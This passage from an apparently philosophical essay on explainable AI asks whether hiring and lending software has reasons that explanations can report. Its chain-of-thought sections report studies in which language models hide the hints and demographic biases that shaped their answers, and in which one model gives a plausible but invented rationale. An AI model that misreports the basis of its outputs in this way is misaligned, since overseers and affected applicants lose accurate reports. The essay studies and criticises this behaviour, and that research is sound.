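Baum and colleagues treat LIME's output only as a starting point. They want a surrogate that has a structure to which we can attribute reasons and that gives roughly the same recommendations as the original for similar inputs. LIME's formula allows this because the surrogate, g, can also be a decision tree or a list of rules, and a rule can state that Yale counts unless there was a bribe. This would supply the missing roles, but reliability would remain a problem. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists the stability of LIME's explanations and their fidelity to the original model as major concerns. Even a surrogate that fits perfectly may reach its outputs differently from the original, which is why some critics regard surrogates as rationalisations.

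### Reading neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) look inside the network instead. They take a set of situations, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits with their correct labels, and record how active a neuron is in each. This list of numbers is the neuron's reasons vector. A proposition such as "the image shows a 3" is the set of situations in which it is true. Roughly, a neuron counts in favor of the proposition if it is more active in those situations than in the rest.

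To measure how strong a reason a neuron is for a proposition, they calculate how it would change the beliefs of someone who initially finds all the situations equally likely. They multiply the probability of each situation by e raised to the neuron's activation there, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This multiplies the odds of the proposition by some factor, and the strength is half the natural logarithm of that factor. In one example, a neuron is a reason for "3" with strength 2.36, so it multiplies the odds by about 112. To interpret a group of neurons, they add the neurons' vectors. A single neuron can be a reason for several propositions at once.

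They then changed the neurons' activity to see whether the output changed as predicted. In a digit classifier with over 99% accuracy, they altered the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a given digit. For nine of the ten digits, this always stopped the network from recognising the digit. Getting it to identify a particular digit that wasn't there worked only about 60% of the time for most digits. They also altered ten neurons in the last layer of a small language model that was classifying film reviews. This flipped 97.9% of its correct "positive" classifications and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones.

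Experiments like these guard against confabulation better than a plausible story does, because changing the alleged reason changes the output. However, the changes to the language model were very large, up to seven times a neuron's current activity. They also came just before the output, so they provide little evidence of how the model had reached its verdict.

Hornischer and Leitgeb also study only epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something, such as that an image shows a 3, but Herbert needs to know the reasons for rejecting an applicant. Learning that neuron 212 counts against shortlisting April would not help him. He would need to know that the neurons that count against shortlisting her also count in favor of, say, "this applicant went to a historically Black college". The method could in principle test for this, and a positive result would be valuable evidence of bias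 by proxy. In the closest experiment, Hornischer and Leitgeb used Alabama census data to train a network to predict incomes, with the aim that its reasons for predicting a high income would be equally strong for men and women. With an income threshold of $25,000, this reduced the difference between men and women without making the network less accurate.

### The reasons that language models write down

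A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in a text called a chain of thought. If the model ranks applicants, this text already looks like a reason explanation, since it can contain considerations and even the point that one cancels another. But the text may not be faithful, meaning that the considerations in it may not be the ones that led to the answer.

A common test adds a hint to a question, for example that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Researchers then take the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models whose parameters anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of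 the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. So if a company shows Herbert only the final answer, he will miss most of the acknowledgements.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The lowest figure came from a strict judge, which counted only cases where the reasoning treated the hint as a reason instead of just mentioning it. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the most generous method gave 97.3% and the strict judge 53.9%. Baum et al. would need the strict standard, because they require an explanation to state both a fact and its role.

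Models also report some influences less often than others. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues about a user's outlook, such as whether he was liberal or conservative. The clues appeared in his message or in a document the model received through a tool, and they either summarized his outlook or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. When answers followed the user's outlook, all 15 models reported this less often if the clue came through a tool, and less often if they had to infer the outlook. A hiring assistant with access to Herbert's emails might likewise infer what sort of manager he likes and recommend accordingly without reporting it, and he would take its agreement as independent support.

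The study closest to April's case is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had seven models, most of them from 2025, decide whether to interview applicants for a software job, using 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. They changed only details such as names and pronouns, and looked for systematic effects on the decision that the models mostly did not mention in their reasoning. Five models favoured women in this way and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black people, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. These biases would have helped April, but Herbert would have been just as unable to see them.

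In a lending task, one of these models received two applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, which had the same ratio, saying that good credit outweighed it. Neither explanation cited religion as a factor. This kind of confabulation is especially awkward for Baum and colleagues because the stated reason is a true and relevant fact. Herbert would not dispute that fact, and he could easily mistake the invented weight given to it for a reasonable difference of judgment.

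#### The case for trusting them

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Baum et al. can partly agree, since they allow an explanation to leave out minor considerations. But a hint that reverses the answer isn't minor, and neither is an applicant's name if it decides whether she gets an interview.

Another defence is that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, a finding *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports from earlier work. This is more reassuring for a difficult proof than for hiring, since a model can probably rank a CV without written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that seem to choose an answer because of an implicit bias and then construct an argument for it.

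The best evidence in favour comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), which tested whether explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. Other language models saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a similar one, with and without its explanation. The questions included whether an employee would soon leave a company. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models tested, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the improvement that perfect predictions would have brought.

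However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer were nearly as useful as the model's own. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations brought 35.9% of the possible improvement and those of other models 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but most of the benefit comes from a sensible account that another model could have written, rather than from self-knowledge.

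Herbert can check the explanation himself by resubmitting April's application under a different name and comparing the rankings and stated reasons. He can repeat this several times, because models do not always give the same answer. If her ranking consistently changes while the system keeps citing her work experience, he has good evidence that the explanation leaves out something that affects her ranking. If her ranking doesn't change, the system may still be ranking her lower because of her college or zip code, and he would have to vary those too.

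## Whether AI systems have reasons to report

If Herbert resubmits April's application under another name and her ranking changes, he knows that her name affects the result, but he doesn't yet know that it is one of the system's reasons. Frost affects whether a car starts, but nobody thinks the car has a reason for not starting. Baum and colleagues therefore need an account on which software can have reasons and a car can't.

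### The functional picture

Baum and colleagues start from the philosopher Maria Alvarez's definition of a motivating reason as something that counts in favour of an action "in the agent's eyes". They read this phrase functionally, so any information that plays "a certain role" in determining the output can count as a reason, whether or not the system is aware of it. If the software ranks April low because its data show little work experience, her lack of experience is its reason for the ranking.

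Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith also understand reasoning in a deflationary sense, following Paul Boghossian's work on inference. On this view, a system reasons if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions given certain premises. They add that this does not commit them to any richer kind of reasoning inside the system.

However, even a fragile glass has a disposition, since it is disposed to break when struck. Schmidt and Steffen use the glass as an example of something that lacks a two-way power, the power either to do something or to refrain, and they find it plausible that current AI systems lack such powers too. The software must then differ from the glass because it goes from premises to a conclusion, which have content. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) stresses that there is nothing to justify unless an output has content, for instance that a person called Lucie is high risk.

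The phrase "a certain role" also needs to be specified. Suppose the software cannot read an accented letter in an applicant's surname, so it fails to load his CV and gives him a default score of zero. The letter determined the output, but it would be odd to call it the system's reason for rejecting him. One could exclude such cases by requiring that information combine with other information as reasons do, by adding weight to one side or cancelling something on the other, as the bribe cancelled April's degree. Some networks might not meet this requirement.

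Dropping awareness is probably the least troublesome part of the account. Semler argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity can act, respond to moral reasons and even have moral understanding without being conscious. But a system could lack both consciousness and any attitude towards the considerations that affect its output, and Semler's argument does not show that hiring software has such attitudes.

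### Graff's objection

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that AI systems have no reasons to report. Graff sorts theories of reason explanation into two families and finds that neither fits explainable AI.

On causal or dispositional theories, a reason explanation cites the states that led to the action, but the agent must also take the consideration to favour what she does. Graff finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black box could ground this normative attitude. Suppose a network turns April's zip code into a lower score, and we can describe every multiplication on the way. We might then add that the network *took* the zip code to count against her. Unless "reason" is just another word for a cause, this adds something to the description, and we have to say what in the network makes it true.

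Hornischer and Leitgeb offer part of an answer, since on their theory a neuron can literally be a reason for a proposition. But they measure how a neuron's activity relates to the situations in which the proposition is true, and a barometer relates to tomorrow's weather in much the same way. They present their work as a first step in David Chalmers's research programme of describing AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as goals. Chalmers said in 2025 that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for finding these. So on causal theories Graff may have shown only that nobody has found the attitude yet.

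On interpretative theories, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing it in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. It doesn't have to identify a particular inner state. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the consideration it cites mattered, and that the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs.

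Suppose a colleague advises Herbert against hiring April because she speaks a foreign language. When he asks why that matters, she says that competitors poach people with languages and the company needs someone who will stay. He now understands her reasoning, even if he disagrees. If a LIME chart gives languages a weight of −0.2, he can ask the same question, but the chart doesn't answer it. An engineer might tell him that past employees with languages tended to leave. That explains where the weight came from, but it doesn't show that staff turnover was the software's reason for counting languages against her.

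Graff also criticizes Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, which draws on Daniel Dennett's theory of intentional systems. Dennett holds that we can often explain and predict what something does by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. People usually give reasons for official decisions in these everyday terms, and Zerilli wants to do the same for machine learning.

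Language models are a harder case for Graff than older hiring software, because they will answer as many questions as Herbert likes. The requirement that their answers be accurate then becomes crucial, and the evidence about their written reasoning gives Graff some support. But if the answers do not have to match any particular inner state, they need only fit the system's conduct as a whole. If an AI agent works on a task for days, drops plans that would defeat its purpose and gives answers that fit what it does next, it is no longer obvious that it lacks recognisable concerns. Graff's argument seems strong against a program that only scores CVs, but weaker against such an agent.

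In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a dissertation defended at Utrecht in March 2026, Graff gives a further argument that also covers agents. Graff thinks none of the main accounts of reasons convincingly settles whether AI systems can have moral reasons, and proposes a Wittgensteinian account on which they have none because they do not share our "form of life". According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. A chatbot could not meet this standard just by giving better answers. But meeting it depends partly on how people treat AI systems, which can change.

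Graff also develops a formal model of reasons, called "numeric default logic", that engineers might build into AI systems. Reasons in this model are the premises of rules that hold by default but can be overridden. Numbers attached to the rules let a system add reasons up, and it could learn these numbers by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Herbert's software could then have one rule that credits a Yale degree and another that withdraws the credit after a bribe, and it could explain a decision by printing the rules that applied. Graff thinks that such a system could respond to morally relevant features in a limited domain without having moral reasons of its own. Such a system would provide much of what Baum and colleagues want in practice.

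Graff prefers the term "causal explanations" for what existing XAI methods provide. *Making AI Intelligible* quotes an example from Alvarez that shows how what explains an action can differ from the agent's reason for it. John punches Peter because he knows that Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge explains the punch, but his reason for it is the betrayal. A causal explanation of April's ranking would be that her zip code lowered her score, which would leave open whether anything treated her zip code as a reason to rank her lower.

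Graff's practical worry is that talk of reasons creates false expectations and possibly over-reliance. If Herbert reads that the system's reason was April's lack of experience, he may assume that something considered her experience and judged it insufficient for the post. This worry is plausible, and researchers could test it. They could give two groups of managers the same information, worded as causes for one group and as reasons for the other, and count how often each group follows bad advice.

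### The argument from usefulness

Schmidt, Baum and Speith, now with Maximilian Schlüter, have continued to defend the claim that AI systems have reasons. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, the undated abstract of their talk, holds that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. Their argument starts from the usefulness of AI systems, which is why we use them, but the abstract gives only this premise and the conclusion. They also answer four objections, which the abstract does not name, so it is unclear whether Graff's is one of them.

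The argument might go as follows, though this is a guess based on the 2022 paper. Baum and colleagues write there that a system that works well responds to facts that are normative reasons, and does so across a broad range of situations, so its good recommendations aren't luck. If Herbert's software reliably picks people who turn out to be good managers, then the facts that raise a candidate's score must largely be facts that count in favor of hiring her, or reliable signs of such facts. It would then be natural to call the facts that raise her score the system's reasons.

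But a smoke alarm also works well for us, and it responds to smoke, which is a reason for us to leave the building. The alarm needs no reasons of its own to do this. Schmidt and her co-authors would have to say what hiring software has that the alarm lacks, perhaps an ability to weigh many considerations against each other.

The argument would also be weakest where Herbert most needs it. When the system marks April down for her race, it isn't working well, so its usefulness doesn't directly justify attributing that reason to it. But we make sense of people's mistakes against a background of mostly sensible behaviour, and we could do the same for software that misreads a CV. This is harder with the image classifier that identified wolves by the snow.

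### Justifying the system instead

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree with Baum's group that a good explanation would supply motivating reasons. But they think methods like LIME can't supply them, so they propose doing without such methods. They describe LIME's simple model as a straight line laid against a curve. The line can match the curve at one point but not everywhere, so the weights that explain why one applicant did not get a loan would not explain the decision about another. They conclude that such explanations are rationalisations.

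That conclusion does not follow, since the reasons against Steve may really differ from the reasons against Stacey. The line needs to follow the curve near Steve's case, and its features need to be the ones the system used.

Their alternative is to justify using a system, which requires only normative reasons. Doctors have trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because they trust the trials and the institutions behind it. An American appeals court asks whether the reasons a trial judge gave are sound, and doesn't try to find out what really motivated her.

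Babic and colleagues apply this to a queue for kidney transplants. Fifty of the patients are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm gives the first fifty places to the white patients. Tom, a Black patient, is 57th. This ranking seems hard to justify, and people can notice that without opening the black box. They argue that people like Tom need a right to a justification instead of a right to an explanation, and they extend this argument to automated hiring.

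Suppose Herbert's company has a good justification for using the software. It picks capable managers, it shortlists Black and white applicants at similar rates, and people have openly debated and approved its criteria. When Herbert sees April in last place, he knows that using the software is reasonable, but he doesn't know whether *this* rejection wrongs her. He may find normative reasons for it, such as other applicants' greater experience. But an employer who turns a woman down because she is Black discriminates against her, even if he could have cited a rival's better grades.

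Babic and colleagues come close to granting this in a footnote, where they accept that evidence of a bribe to the trial judge would matter on appeal. They treat the bribe as an extreme exception, but discrimination is an ordinary case where the basis for a decision matters. They also allow that we may want Tom's race never to enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. Enforcing that rule requires finding out what enters the calculation, and a list of the inputs won't reveal every proxy for race.

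They could reply that a company can decide in advance which considerations are acceptable. In one of their examples, a law school agrees to consider only college grades and admission-test scores, and uses machine learning to find the best combination. Hiring software that used only experience, grades and languages would remove much of the worry about April. It might also be simple enough for Herbert to read directly. Babic and colleagues favour such models for critical decisions where feasible.

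Babic and colleagues therefore answer a different question from the one Herbert faces. A justification can show that the company may use the software, but Herbert can't learn from it what he would be doing if he followed this recommendation, which is what the epistemic condition concerns. Babic and colleagues say that the people responsible for an unjustified decision are blameworthy, but they don't explain how Herbert becomes one of those people.

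### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

A common defence of simplified explanations is that people are no more transparent than machines. Zerilli, for example, asks only that an explanation of a system be as good a guide to its behaviour as people's explanations are to their own behaviour. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers then secretly switched the pictures. Most participants didn't notice and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had never made.

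Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies by looking at what such people do next. Participants who were asked to choose again later kept picking the face they had defended. A similar study by Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their political opinions. Many adopted the opinions attributed to them and still held them a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them. Peters concludes that people who state a reason often commit themselves to acting on it. If a recruiter says that she rejected someone for lack of experience and soon afterwards ignores the same lack in another applicant, others will criticise her as inconsistent. So a reason she invented can come to guide her decisions.

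LIME's explanations don't change how the system they explain makes decisions. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation cites age, which happens to be correlated with ethnicity. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. A judge who gave the same false explanation might at least start paying attention to age.

This would not help April. A commitment affects only later decisions, so she would still have been rejected because of her race. Peters also infers from the rarity of complaints that people mostly act consistently with the reasons they give. But rejected applicants seldom see each other's files, so a recruiter could be inconsistent for years without anyone noticing.

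Peters says only that explanation systems *currently* lack this effect. A language model can receive its earlier reasons as input, and developers can train it to stick to them, but it may still fail to do so. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did not keep to its principle against active measures from one dilemma to the next, an inconsistency that a person would be expected to explain.

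Robert Brandom treats commitments of this kind as central to reasoning. He holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others may ask you to defend. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom to argue that the complexity of neural networks does not stop AI systems from being rational agents. A system has a place in the "space of reasons" as soon as it can take part with other speakers in giving and asking for reasons. Marchettoni thinks this reopens the debate about explainability, perhaps because Herbert could question such a system as he would a colleague.

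Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that only a moral agent can give reasons, because assertion is an action and speakers can be held responsible for the quality of their testimony. If nobody is responsible for a machine's outputs, they argue, there is a "testimony gap" as well as a responsibility gap.

Marchettoni disagrees with them over whether the game requires only the right moves or also a player whom others can hold to those moves. Either answer raises a problem for Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith. If AI systems can take on commitments, people may start to see them as possible targets of blame, which could distract from the humans involved, as Lima and colleagues feared. If they can't, Herbert gets reasons that nobody is committed to. The functional picture avoids the first problem because it requires so little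 for something to count as a reason. Herbert can solve the second himself by accepting a consideration and giving it to April as *his* reason for rejecting her, which commits him to it when he assesses the next applicant.

### If Graff is right

Most of the responsibility argument does not require software to have reasons, since any explanation that puts Herbert in a position to know what he is doing is enough. Only the preference for *reason* explanations depends on the disputed claim that software has reasons, and Baum and colleagues concede that other kinds of explanation can also enable responsibility.

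In the simplest case, Herbert might learn from a causal explanation that April would have come third instead of last if she had been white and everything else had been the same. That is enough to reveal the discrimination, whether or not the system regarded her race as a point against her.

Disagreements about the role of a fact are more complicated, but causal explanations can deal with these too. In the bribery example, an explanation of how the bribe and the Yale degree interact would give Herbert the information he needs, and he can judge for himself which *ought* to matter.

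Herbert would lose the evidence that a colleague's judgement gives him. If an experienced recruiter takes a consideration seriously, that is some evidence that it deserves to be taken seriously, even before she explains why. On Graff's view, a weight in a network reflects no such judgement, and is only as good as the data and track record behind it. So if the software marks April down because people like her tend to leave, Herbert should check how many earlier employees with her profile left, and how soon. If the figures are right, he has a normative reason that he can act on himself, whether or not the system ever had that reason.

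This leaves Herbert to do more of the work himself. Baum and colleagues can fairly say that a busy manager will understand "she is likely to leave within a year" more quickly than a table of interacting causes. Their preference for reason explanations then rests on a practical claim about what helps managers decide well, and an experiment could disprove that claim.
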